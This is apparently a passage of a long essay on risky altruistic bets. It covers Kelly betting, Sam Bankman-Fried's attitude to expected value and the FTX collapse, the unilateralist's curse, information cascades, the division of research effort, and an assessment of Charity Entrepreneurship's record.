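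Some altruists reject the Kelly rule for small donors. A donor who has set aside $5,000 for a cause that receives $100 million a year could bet all of it at even odds, with a 51% chance of winning, and risk only 0.005% of the cause's money. The Kelly rule would allow the cause as a whole to bet 2%. If the donor loses, other donors will still pay for the best projects.

This argument works only if the donors' bets are independent. If 10,000 such donors put their $5,000 into the same cryptocurrency, they have staked half of the cause's annual budget on one bet. The argument also fails when one donor supplies a large share of the money.

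### Bankman-Fried's view of risk

By 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried was such a donor. In an interview that year, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours introduced him as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist projects and to longtermist ones, which give priority to the long-term future. He had founded Alameda Research, a trading firm, and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Savoie cited in June 2022 as a project that succeeded although experienced people had advised against it.

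In that interview, Bankman-Fried estimated that donors could spend at least $100 billion before they risked running out of good uses for it. He concluded that someone who wants to do good should aim for enormous successes. He agreed completely when his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said it would be madness for a person to gamble $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing, but "not so crazy" from an altruistic point of view.

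Constantin doubts that returns stay constant at that scale. Twice as much money may buy twice as many mosquito nets, but Bankman-Fried's foundation mostly supported small, new organisations, and the best of those get funded first, so extra money goes to weaker ones. Scott Alexander joked that the first dollar pays for a superstar lobbying group and the ten billionth for a tramp with "LABIYIST" scrawled on his shirt.

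Bankman-Fried went further in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler published in March 2022. The economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should be risk-neutral about the welfare of society. "Yes, that I feel very strongly about," he said. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing.

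Bankman-Fried checked that the two Earths would be in separate universes, since people might otherwise have settled the second one anyway. He also asked how anyone could be sure the offer was real, but accepted the hypothetical. Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, and mentioned the St Petersburg paradox, in which a coin-tossing game has infinite expected value but nobody would pay much to play it. Bankman-Fried replied, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

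This is the same bet as the one above with a 1 in 840 chance of surviving ten rounds, except that the stake would include everyone on Earth. His answer to this thought experiment harmed nobody, but it shows that he was willing to follow expected value even when a loss would end all later chances.

His business decisions often sounded more ordinary. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been the most optimistic person at his company about starting FTX, and had given it a 20% chance of success. Constantin thinks this was an obviously good bet for anyone, selfish or altruistic, because the possible profits were huge and the possible losses small. Starting such a company doesn't require an unusual theory of risk, and the founders can stop if it fails.

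### The warnings about Alameda

In 2018, four years before these interviews, colleagues told leaders of effective altruism that Bankman-Fried couldn't be trusted. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reports these warnings, based on documents and interviews with seven people.

Bankman-Fried had launched Alameda in autumn 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main institutions. Nearly all the early staff were effective altruists, and the founders planned to give half the profits to the movement's causes. Naia Bouscal, a former engineer there, said that the firm didn't know how much money it had and that Bankman-Fried kept pushing for more trades than it could account for.

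In April 2018 four executives confronted him. In their planning document, they accused him of gross negligence, of misreporting numbers and of failing to tell investors about poor results. They offered to buy him out if he stepped down as chief executive. He refused, and the rest of the management team resigned, along with about half of the 30 employees.

In the weeks before the confrontation and the months after it, Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to William MacAskill, a co-founder of the Centre, to Nick Beckstead, who later ran Bankman-Fried's foundation, and to Holden Karnofsky, according to four people who knew of the conversations. TIME's sources said people played down the concerns or treated them as a typical start-up quarrel. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions because an independent investigation was under way, and Karnofsky didn't respond,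 so this account comes mainly from one side.

Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) reports that the Centre's trustees considered the allegations in 2018 and took no action. Bankman-Fried left its board in 2019 but kept MacAskill's support. When Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter, asked in 2022 whether MacAskill would vouch for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" Bankman-Fried's foundation gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in less than nine months that year, including over $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill.

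Nobody who gave the warnings had foreseen fraud on the scale that followed or reported a specific crime. Semafor also mentions the argument that the Centre's leaders didn't have the expertise to judge the allegations. Both points help explain why the leaders didn't expose him, but they didn't need proof of fraud to become more cautious.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of founders who look this successful are seriously dishonest, and that a walkout like the one at Alameda is ten times as likely under a dishonest founder as under an honest one. After the walkout, the chance that the founder is dishonest rises from 5% to 34%. A friend could still reasonably think the founder was probably honest, but 34% is far too high for someone who will look after other people's money. It would justify asking for an independent audit before accepting a large donation from the founder or vouching for them.

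Bankman-Fried's later wealth shouldn't have reassured anyone much, because an honest exchange and a fraudulent one can look equally successful until customers ask for their money back. His success also gave him influence, which one early employee told TIME discouraged people from speaking out, especially if they wanted to work in the movement.

### The collapse and the repayments

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. It had been borrowing against a token it had issued itself, so a fall in the token's price could bring down the whole business. It had also been using customers' deposits. In 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan said customers had lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion.

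In June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). The court called the evidence "robust" and wrote that he had spent customers' money on property, political contributions and investments while publicly assuring them that it was safe. He still says he is innocent, and in September he asked the Supreme Court to review the case.

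Most customers have since got their money back in dollar terms. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) reports that a payment of about $900 million, due to begin on 31 July 2026, would bring the total paid to customers with approved claims to 105% of what FTX owed them, and the total paid to lenders with approved digital-asset claims to 103%. Some claims are still in dispute.

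The 105% is less generous than it sounds, because the bankruptcy court valued each customer's cryptocurrency at its price on the day FTX filed. Customers who would have kept their coins missed the later rise in prices, and they waited years for the money. At the sentencing, one victim said the claim that everyone had been made whole was a "continuous lie". He said he had lost money he wanted for a family home, according to Good Morning America.

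Kaplan gave Bankman-Fried no credit for the possibility that some people would recover their losses. That seems right, since someone who gambles with a neighbour's savings wrongs the neighbour even if the money later comes back.

The bankruptcy also shows how ruin can force a gambler to give up other bets too early. FTX had invested $500 million in the AI company Anthropic, and its administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) calculates that, if investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, the stake would be worth $117.6 billion on paper, ignoring the effect of shares issued since. That is more than ten times the losses Kaplan listed. Nobody could have counted on such a rise, but a successful long shot can't make up for a funder's other losses if bankruptcy forces its sale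 first.

### Betting with other people's money

Kaplan linked the crime to the way Bankman-Fried made decisions, saying he had been "betting on expected value" and had weighed the risk of getting caught against the chance of large gains, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Kaplan also cited testimony from Caroline Ellison, Alameda's former chief executive, that Bankman-Fried would happily toss a coin that might destroy the world if the other side made it twice as good.

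Sam Bankman-Fried's defence argued that he made decisions "with math in his head" and without malice. A prosecutor replied that this meant he would commit fraud again if he thought the mathematics justified it (Axios, *It haunts me every day*, 2024).

It's hard to tell how far his beliefs about risk caused the fraud. Many people have stolen from customers without any theory of expected value, and most people who accept long odds never steal. A founder who puts their own savings into an 18% chance, or a funder who knowingly pays for one, isn't taking customers' money as he did. His case is therefore poor evidence against lawful long shots, and it is little help in deciding whether the founder in the running example should go ahead.

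Bankman-Fried's case is better evidence of a particular error in calculating expected value. Vipul Naik, in *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism*, points out that Bankman-Fried argued as if zero were the worst possible result, because a donor who goes broke has nothing to give. Someone who holds other people's money can lose that too, which is much worse than having nothing to give.

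Suppose a founder has $1 million of their own and $9 million in customers' deposits, and bets the deposits on a 30% chance of doubling them. If the bet wins, the founder returns the deposits and keeps $9 million. If it loses, the founder's $1 million goes towards repaying customers, who lose the other $8 million. In millions of dollars, the expected results are

founder: 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 1 = a gain of 2.0

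customers: −0.7 × 8 = a loss of 5.6

everyone together: a loss of 3.6.

The founder expects to gain from a bet that does harm overall, and planning to give the winnings away doesn't change that. With a 70% chance of winning, the bet has a positive expected value for everyone combined, but the customers, who never agreed to it, still lose $2.4 million on average and get nothing in return.

Naik thinks some of the encouragement to take risks came from effective altruism. He notes that 80,000 Hours advised ambitious people to have a backup plan, but discussed only plans that would protect them, not their customers or staff. Six days after the bankruptcy, 80,000 Hours added a note to its interview with Bankman-Fried saying it no longer endorsed him as a positive example.

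A commenter under Naik's post warned against applying the lesson too widely. In research, invention and charity, most attempts achieve little and a few achieve a great deal, so people who judge by the typical result take too little risk. But a financial exchange can make money year after year and then collapse, so people who judge it by its usual results will think it is much safer than it is. A founder should therefore ask whether the rare, extreme outcome of their project is a great success or a disaster, and who would suffer in a disaster.

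The founder in the running example might want the service to hold families' savings. That money should stay in a separate account that an outside auditor checks, and the founder shouldn't count it as project funds, however good the odds seem.

A funder with $9 million could then pay the $900,000, but it should first check which of its other grants would fail for the same reason. If it already has $450,000 in a project that needs the same minister's approval, it should treat the two as one bet of 15% of its money. That is above the Kelly limit of 10%, so it should find a partner to share the cost. Before the project succeeds, it should also speak to people who have left the founder's organisation, because afterwards it will have much more to lose from hearing bad news.

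## When others share the risk or the work

By running a pilot before committing the whole $1 million, the founder expects to gain about 22 units over the conventional use of the money. That figure leaves out people outside the project. Suppose the pilot has a 2% chance of doing 3,000 units of harm to others, perhaps because a faulty service would make families stop trusting the district's clinics. The expected result is then

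22 − 0.02 × 3,000 = a loss of 38 units.

The pilot is worth running only if the chance of harm is below about 0.7%. The founder reaches the full project about 23% of the time. If the harm could happen only at that stage, the expected harm would fall from 60 units to about 14, and a small gain would remain. So the founder should try to leave the dangerous part until after the pilot.

Few people can tell a 0.5% chance of harm from a 2% chance, so careful people will often disagree about whether such a project should go ahead. If several of them could each run it, whoever worries least will tend to make the decision.

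### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five teams could run this pilot and agree about everything except the chance of harm, which they put at 0.5%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3.5%. The average estimate is 2%, and four teams rightly decide against running it. The team that estimated 0.5% expects a gain of 7 units and goes ahead.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) gave the name "unilateralist's curse" to the tendency of a harmful act to be done when any one of several well-meaning parties can do it alone. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits in 1859. Many other people could have done so earlier. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

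In their model, each party estimates an act's value and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the act's true value is −1, a party goes ahead only when its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of five parties goes ahead is

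1 − (1 − 0.159)⁵ = 58%.

With twenty parties it is 97%.

Many people judge one option, and the highest estimate determines what happens. The highest of several estimates is usually too high, even though nobody in the model is selfish or optimistic by nature. The optimizer's curse works the same way, except that one person compares many options.

### When everyone has a veto

Good acts suffer from the same problem when every party has to agree. If an act's true value is +1, each party approves it 84% of the time, but all five approve it only

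0.841⁵ = 42% of the time.

Bostrom and his co-authors point to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may come from honest disagreement about what would do good. A founder who needs approval from a ministry, a hospital, an ethics board, a landlord and a funder faces a similar problem. If four approve and one refuses, the refusal is weak evidence that the project is bad, because even a good project would usually get at least one refusal.

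The rule for making the decision can therefore matter as much as anyone's judgment. The table applies the same model to five parties.

| Rule | Chance that an act worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that an act worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one party can act | 58% | Almost 100% |
| All five must agree | Almost 0% | 42% |
| One party, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
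| All five act on their average estimate | 1% | 99% |

These figures apply when the parties make independent errors. If all five rely on the same mistaken report, neither a vote nor an average will correct the error.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and his co-authors proposed a principle of conformity. Under this principle, someone who is acting for the common good and could do or block something alone should become less willing to do so. The reduction should be large enough that the group as a whole no longer acts too often or too rarely. They discussed three ways to follow the principle.

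Sharing evidence and reasoning is often the best course, but the parties may not know who else is considering the act, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous. For example, scientists who have accidentally made a deadlier virus can't consult widely about whether to publish their findings without revealing that the virus exists. People also continue to disagree after they have heard all the evidence.

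Each party can instead correct its own estimate. A sensible bidder at an auction asks what the item is worth if everyone else has bid less, since that is the only case in which the bidder will win. A founder can likewise ask, "If everyone else who could do this has decided not to, what do they know?" Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious the parties should be if the true values of possible acts follow a bell curve around zero, with the same spread as the errors in the parties' estimates. Two parties should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1. A party relying on its own judgment alone would set the bar at 0. With four parties, raising it to 1 cuts the chance that someone does an act worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while an act worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

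People who reason carefully can avoid most of the curse without speaking to each other, but they need to know roughly how many others could act, how reliable everyone's estimates are, and whether the others are making the same correction. If the other three have already raised their bar to 1, their inaction is weaker evidence against the act than if they would act on any positive estimate. Bostrom and his co-authors doubted that most people could do this in practice.

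The parties can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do, a policy the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought." Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards acting, but more realistic rules are to follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

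It is less clear who should have a vote. If three companies could release a modified insect and two of them want to, a vote among the three would approve it, even if nearly all of the millions of people living nearby opposed it. Some of the people best able to judge the insect may also have no vote, because they decided years ago that such work was too dangerous and never learned to do it. Bostrom and his co-authors left the question open. It seems right for a founder whose project could hurt others to include at least some of them, since they have the strongest reason to look for problems.

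### How much the curse matters in practice

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but thought that society already deals with much of the problem. If a computer program identifies a promising malaria drug but also flags possible side effects, the chemist using it should almost certainly still pass the drug on, because later testing exists largely to catch such dangers. Similarly, most entrepreneurs are wrong to think they will succeed, but a market economy depends on people trying ideas that the majority thinks are worthless.

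Armstrong thought the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, for areas with weak regulation and for new technologies. When companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, governments had no effective way to control pollution, so the fuel's designers needed to be much more careful than they were. Armstrong thought future AI would meet all three conditions.

His reply depends on somebody being there to catch the mistake, and nobody inspected Austin's rabbits. A founder can ask who would notice if the project started to hurt people, and whether they could stop it in time. The founder can be fairly bold at the pilot stage if a regulator with a good record would do this, but should get other people's estimates of the harm before starting if nobody would.

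*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. Its examples of people who did great good by acting alone include Ignaz Semmelweis, Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman. The essay argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the threat of losing funding or promotion, so anyone who wants to stop a project should have to describe the specific harm it would do.

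That last demand is reasonable, and the founder's 3,000 units would meet it. The list of heroes is weaker evidence, like other stories of successful mavericks, and some of the heroes don't fit the model. One reader pointed out under the essay that the curse concerns people who share an aim and disagree about how to achieve it. Slaveholders did not share Tubman's aim, so their opposition to her wasn't a random error in estimating the common good.

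An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) acknowledged the historical objection that its principle seemed to tell Galileo to obey the Church, and called this embarrassing. It gave two possible explanations for why acting alone might have done more good than harm in the past. Humanity may simply have been lucky, in which case people should still follow the principle now. Or people may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. If they are still that deferential, removing the curse without also reducing the deference could make things worse.

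The right amount of caution therefore varies between fields. The curse is probably strong where careers depend on being first, as in much of modern science. In fields where hardly anyone dares to try anything unusual, a founder has less reason to add to the caution. Extra caution also does harm there, because people who follow each other's decisions stop learning from each other.

### How a group stops learning

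An information cascade occurs when it makes sense for people to follow earlier decisions and ignore what they know themselves. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, used their own paper as an example. A referee who hears that another journal has rejected it will sensibly lean towards rejecting it too. A third referee, who hears about both rejections, will lean further. Eventually a referee will reject the paper whatever they think of it.

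The same thing can happen to a founder who goes from one funder to the next. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and each funder's private impression of it is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that the funders see each other's decisions but not the reasons for them.

1. Ann has only her own impression to go on. It is unfavourable, so she refuses.
2. Bob can tell from her refusal what Ann thought. If his impression is also unfavourable, he refuses. If it is favourable, the two impressions cancel out and he tosses a coin.
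3. Carol sees that both have refused. She knows that Ann's impression was unfavourable and that Bob's probably was, so before she looks at the project she gives it a 25% chance of being good. A favourable impression of her own would raise that only to 43%, so she refuses in any case.
4. Dan learns nothing from Carol's refusal, because she would have refused whatever she thought. He is in the same position that she was in, and so is everyone after him.

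When organisations reject a project because others already have, the founder learns no more from twenty refusals than from the first two, even though everyone involved has behaved sensibly. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which patients waiting for a transplant seem to do something similar, turning down good kidneys because earlier patients did.

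If p is the accuracy of each impression, the chance that a long line of people settles on the right decision is

p(p + 1) ÷ 2(1 − p + p²).

If a funder deciding alone would be right 70% of the time, funders who decide in turn, seeing earlier decisions but not the impressions behind them, would do only slightly better, at 75%. If fifteen funders instead shared their impressions and went with the majority, they would be right 95% of the time.

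A cascade rests on so little evidence that a little more can break it. Suppose the founder, after several refusals, publishes a favourable trial that is only as reliable as one funder's impression. The next funder then starts at 43%, and a favourable impression raises that to 64%, enough to approve the grant. A cheap pilot can therefore be worth running for its effect on funders, even if the founder learns little from it.

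It also matters who decides first. If Ann is known to be slightly better informed than the others, Bob will follow her at once and everyone's decision will depend on her impression alone. According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Jewish high court voted in reverse order of seniority, and some courts, including the US Navy's, still do something similar. A founder may likewise do better to approach a few lesser-known funders before the most prestigious one, whose refusal the others might copy.

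People who trust themselves too much can help everyone else. In the example, Bob tosses a coin when his impression conflicts with Ann's. If he were slightly overconfident, he would always follow his own impression, and Carol could then tell what it was. The group's chance of ending up right would rise from 75% to 81%. Bob would be no worse off, because his evidence is evenly balanced. But someone who ignored ten well-founded refusals would help the group while making themselves much more likely to be wrong.

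The model is deliberately extreme because each funder can only say yes or no. A funder who gives a score out of 100, or offers a small grant instead of a large one, reveals more about what they think, which makes a cascade less likely. Founders therefore have another reason to ask for a score when a funder turns them down.

### Dividing the work

Even when people share all their evidence and agree on what it shows, they may do better to work on different things. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that the photographs are more promising. So each chemist uses the photographs, and in Kitcher's example they still haven't solved the problem.

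Kitcher assumed that the chance that a method succeeds rises with the number of people using it, but more and more slowly. In one version, with n people it is

maximum chance × (1 − e^(−kn)),

where k measures how quickly the method responds to extra people. To see what this implies, suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.2, and the maximum chances are 50% for the photographs and 30% for the models. To keep the sums simple, assume as Kitcher did that the two methods can't both work. If all 20 use the photographs, they have a 49% chance of finding the structure. If 11 use the photographs and 9 build models, the chance is 70%. The last few people on the better method add almost nothing, while the first few on the worse one add a lot.

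The people building models don't have to believe that their method is better. Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thought this was better for geology than if they had all given up, even if the arguments against the theory were good at the time.

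He also showed that ambition can produce a sensible division of work. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. When one method gets crowded, a chemist can improve their odds by switching to the other. With the figures above, the chemists settle at 14 on the photographs and 6 on the models, which gives a 68% chance of finding the structure, close to the best possible. A founder who takes up a neglected idea partly to become famous may serve the field quite well.

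Some methods need several people before they make any progress, so nobody gains by being the first to switch, and everyone may stay where they are. Kitcher's solution was for a laboratory head to move a whole team at once. Someone with such an idea should look for partners or a large enough grant before starting, because one person working alone may achieve nothing and convince others that the idea has failed.

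### Disagreement that lasts long enough

Unlike Kitcher's chemists, who know how good each method is, people usually have to find out by trying, and they may stop too early. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem with simulated groups. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) describes his model using the example of doctors. An old drug works 50% of the time and a new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors don't know whether the new one is better or worse. Each doctor uses the drug they currently prefer and shares the results with their contacts. If everyone drops the new drug after a run of bad luck, nobody collects more evidence about it and the mistake becomes permanent.

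Zollman found that groups of doctors took longer to agree when each heard from only two others than when each heard from everyone, but they were more often right. Unlucky results spread more slowly, so a few doctors were still using the new drug when better results came in. Starting with doctors who were more stubborn had a similar benefit.

People have cited this as a reason for researchers to communicate less. Rosenstock and her co-authors reran the simulations with a wider range of figures and found that poor communication helped only on hard problems, where there were few researchers, little data at a time and a small difference between the options. With six doctors who each treated 1,000 patients a round, it raised the chance of success by only about two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time. At 53%, it no longer raised the chance of success and only slowed the doctors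 down. Rosenstock and her colleagues concluded that telling people to share less is bad advice, because a real group seldom knows how hard its problem is.

They thought a more general version of the finding does hold up: groups do better if their members keep trying different approaches for a while before they agree. Other models give similar results. In *Better than Best*'s simulations, groups whose members copied a randomly chosen solution that was better than their own could beat groups whose members always copied the best one available.

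Research on stomach ulcers is a well-known case of scientists agreeing too soon. In the middle of the twentieth century they gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and only later discovered the bacterium responsible for most of them. The usual explanation is that a large study by Palmer, a prominent specialist, had suggested that the human stomach contained no bacteria. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) re-examines that explanation through a computer analysis of texts from the period, so it's safer to use the case as an example of premature agreement than as proof that one study caused it.

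This is a reason for funders to keep a few people working on an unpopular idea after the first poor results, at low cost and with a set review date. A founder who is one of those people should publish everything, including failures, because stubborn people who keep their results to themselves may never find out who was right.

### Which decisions need agreement

Kitcher's chemists and Zollman's doctors gain from having someone try the less popular option, while Austin's neighbours would have gained if he had asked around first. The main difference is who is harmed by a mistake. A chemist whose models lead nowhere has wasted some time and the others have learned something, whereas Austin's mistake harmed farmers who had no say in it.

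So a founder doesn't need a consensus if failure would waste only their own time and the money of a funder who knows the odds. Several such founders may all be too optimistic, as the curse predicts, but the field still benefits from what they learn. If one party's mistake could hurt everyone, the founder should seek agreement before acting. Medical research, like that of the simulated doctors, can involve both kinds of decision. A researcher can decide to study an unpopular drug without anyone's permission, but giving it to patients requires their consent and usually an ethics board's approval.

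Agreement from a majority of well-informed people, including some who might be harmed, is usually a better standard than giving everyone a veto, which would block most good projects in the five-party example. If a project could do irreversible harm, as releasing an insect that will spread across a continent could, it makes sense to require more than a majority, even though some good projects will be lost.

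In either case, people should report their own impressions, even if they plan to act on the group's view. Daoust's *Should Agents Be Immodest?* gives the example of a jury of 99 people who each reason differently and vote without discussing the case. If each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time, so every juror should trust the verdict more than their own opinion. But the verdict is this reliable only because the jurors vote on their own judgment. If they all adopted the first juror's opinion before voting, it would be right only 60% of the time.

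If the most optimistic of the five teams gave its estimate of 0.5% first and the others each moved halfway towards it, the average would fall from 2% to 1.25% without any new evidence. The teams should instead write down their estimates separately and reveal them all at once.

A reader of the essay defending unilateral action summed up this policy as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." The team that estimated 0.5% can keep arguing that the others are too worried, and may persuade them. Until it does, it should use the group's estimate of 2% and not run the pilot, or redesign it so that a failure wouldn't affect the clinics.

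## Judging a set of unconventional bets afterwards

Suppose the founder's pilot passes, a funder pays the remaining $900,000, and the full project produces nothing. The founder and the funder had put the chance of success at 18%, so they expected a bet like this to fail about four times in five. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether they were right to try, though the organisation that refused the project may feel vindicated.

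### What one result shows

At this stage a success is worth 2,000 units and the conventional use of the money 180, so the project was a good bet if its chance of success was above 9%. Suppose the funder, looking back, thinks the chance was equally likely to have been 18% or only 5%. The project would fail 82% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second. After a failure, the probability that it was a good bet is

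0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.95) = 46%,

down from 50%. A success would have raised the probability to 78%. Successes are rarer and therefore more informative, but even then there is more than a one in five chance that the funder made a bad bet and got lucky.

A longer record is more useful. If 20 independent projects each have an 18% chance of success, they will all fail only about 2% of the time. A funder who claimed 18% and has nothing to show after 20 attempts should admit that the estimates were too high. But if each project has a 5% chance, all 20 will fail

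0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time,

so a funder who claimed 5% may well have been right. It would take 59 failures in a row before such bad luck became less than 5% likely.

A policy of backing unconventional projects that fail 95% of the time can be good or bad, depending on how much good the successes do. Suppose a funder makes 20 grants of $1 million, each with a 5% chance of success, and the same money spent conventionally would have produced 4,000 units of good, or 200 per grant. If a success is worth 6,000 units, the unconventional grants produce 300 each on average, so the policy is good, even though there is a 36% chance that all 20 fail. If a success is worth 3,000 units, they produce only 150 each on average, so the policy is bad, even though there is a 26% chance that at least two succeed and together produce more than the conventional grants would have.

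### The record of Charity Entrepreneurship

Savoie's own organisation, Ambitious Impact, has now made more than 50 bets on new charities through its Charity Entrepreneurship programme. Programme staff research ideas and then train founders to carry them out. Charity Entrepreneurship (2025) describes research rounds that began with 130 to 240 ideas and ended with three or four recommendations.

Charity Entrepreneurship estimated in *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* (2023) that 40% of its charities were at least as cost-effective as the strongest in their fields, such as those GiveWell recommends. Another 40% were in a "steady state", meaning they were doing less good or their results were less clear. Every new charity spent its first year in this group. The other 20% had closed or might close. The programme had launched 23 charities by then, so the top group would have been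 about nine.

These were the organisation's own estimates, in a post that also invited people to apply. One reader called the success rates "implausibly good", because the charities were young and small and many charities achieve little. Another pointed out a possible circularity. If staff choose an idea because their research rates it highly, and then use the same research to estimate what the charity has achieved, they will tend to find that they chose well, because any mistake that got the idea chosen will also inflate the estimate.

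Savoie agreed that this was a real concern, and thought the best answer was to have outsiders with no reason to favour his charities assess them. But he expected charities to succeed more often than companies, because few charities compete to do the most good per dollar. He also used a modest definition of success. A charity spending $1 million a year could count as a success if it was twice as cost-effective as GiveWell's best, whereas investors in start-ups would hardly notice a company that small. He guessed that perhaps one in 25 of his charities had a significant chance of growing to an enormous size. The same set of charities could therefore have a success rate of 40% under his definition, or less than 4% if success meant growing that large.

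The following year, Charity Entrepreneurship (2024) reported that about three in five of its charities were "highly promising" at launch, up from two in five. This rating is a forecast, so only later results can show whether the charities had improved.

Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026) gives a newer figure from Samantha Kagel, who became chief executive in December 2025. She said about 25% of the charities close within two years, "and I think that number could be higher!" She thinks a high failure rate is best for a hits-based portfolio, and that the real failures are charities that continue too long with middling results.

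In 2023 the organisation expected one in five charities to close eventually, so closures seem to have come faster than it predicted. With about 50 charities, though, the difference between 20% and 25% is only two or three closures. A rise could mean that the charities got worse or that founders got quicker at stopping. Funding also affects what happens to a charity. Healthier Hens, which the programme launched in 2021, cut back to a volunteer operation in 2023 because of funding problems, which may reflect donors' priorities more than how much its work helped hens.

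Kagel is right that a very low closure rate would be suspicious, because it would suggest that the charities were taking few risks or ignoring bad results. But more closures help only if the charities that close were doing less good than their money and staff could do elsewhere.

A two-year closure rate should also leave out charities founded less than two years ago. If 9 of the 36 older charities closed within their first two years, the rate is 25%. Including 14 newer charities, and so dividing by 50, would make it look like 18%.

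### What outsiders have checked

According to Giving What We Can's *AIM*, no impact-focused evaluator is known to have directly evaluated the incubation programme as a whole. Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research organisation, has come closest. *Optimizing Cost-Effectiveness for Impact-Driven Charities* describes a method that IPA staff designed for the programme and tested on three charities. The method was meant as a tool for Charity Entrepreneurship to use, and the paper doesn't give a verdict on that organisation's record.

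Some individual charities have had closer scrutiny. In 2023 GiveWell awarded $3.3 million over three years to Suvita, which sends vaccination reminders to families in India. GiveWell later gave nearly $2 million to Ansh, which trains hospital staff to care for premature babies through skin-to-skin contact. These grants are better evidence than a charity's own estimate, because GiveWell could have spent the money elsewhere. But evaluators mostly examine charities that already look promising, so their findings don't represent the whole set. Ambitious Impact tells donors that independent assessments have put its charities at up to 30 times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers, but that figure describes the best of them, and a donor to the whole programme needs the average.

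Many of the other figures are projections. In 2023 Kaya Guides, which treats depression in India through WhatsApp, estimated that it could be 45 times as cost-effective as giving people cash. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Impact Review*, a later collection of updates by the charities, gives its result so far as "0.7× more cost-effective" than cash. Judging by the other figures in the update, this means 0.7 times as cost-effective. The team now hopes to reach about five times by the end of 2026, mainly by cutting the cost per person from $140 to $25. It may succeed, but anyone who had counted the 2023 estimate as a result would have greatly overstated what the charity had achieved.

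### A success and a closure

Kagel's first example of a success is the Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), which began in 2020 and helps governments get lead out of paint. Lead permanently damages children's health and mental development, and very few people were working on the problem. After eight months LEEP secured its first policy change, in Malawi. Charity Entrepreneurship estimated that this would reduce lead poisoning in about 215,000 children and save the equivalent of 43,000 years of healthy life. By July 2026 LEEP was working with governments in more than 40 countries to protect an estimated 50 million children.

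The evaluator Founders Pledge estimated that LEEP prevents one child's exposure to lead for about $1, while LEEP's own estimate was $14 per year of healthy life. Both figures are partly forecasts, because the true costs depend on whether paint makers obey the new rules and how soon governments would have acted without LEEP.

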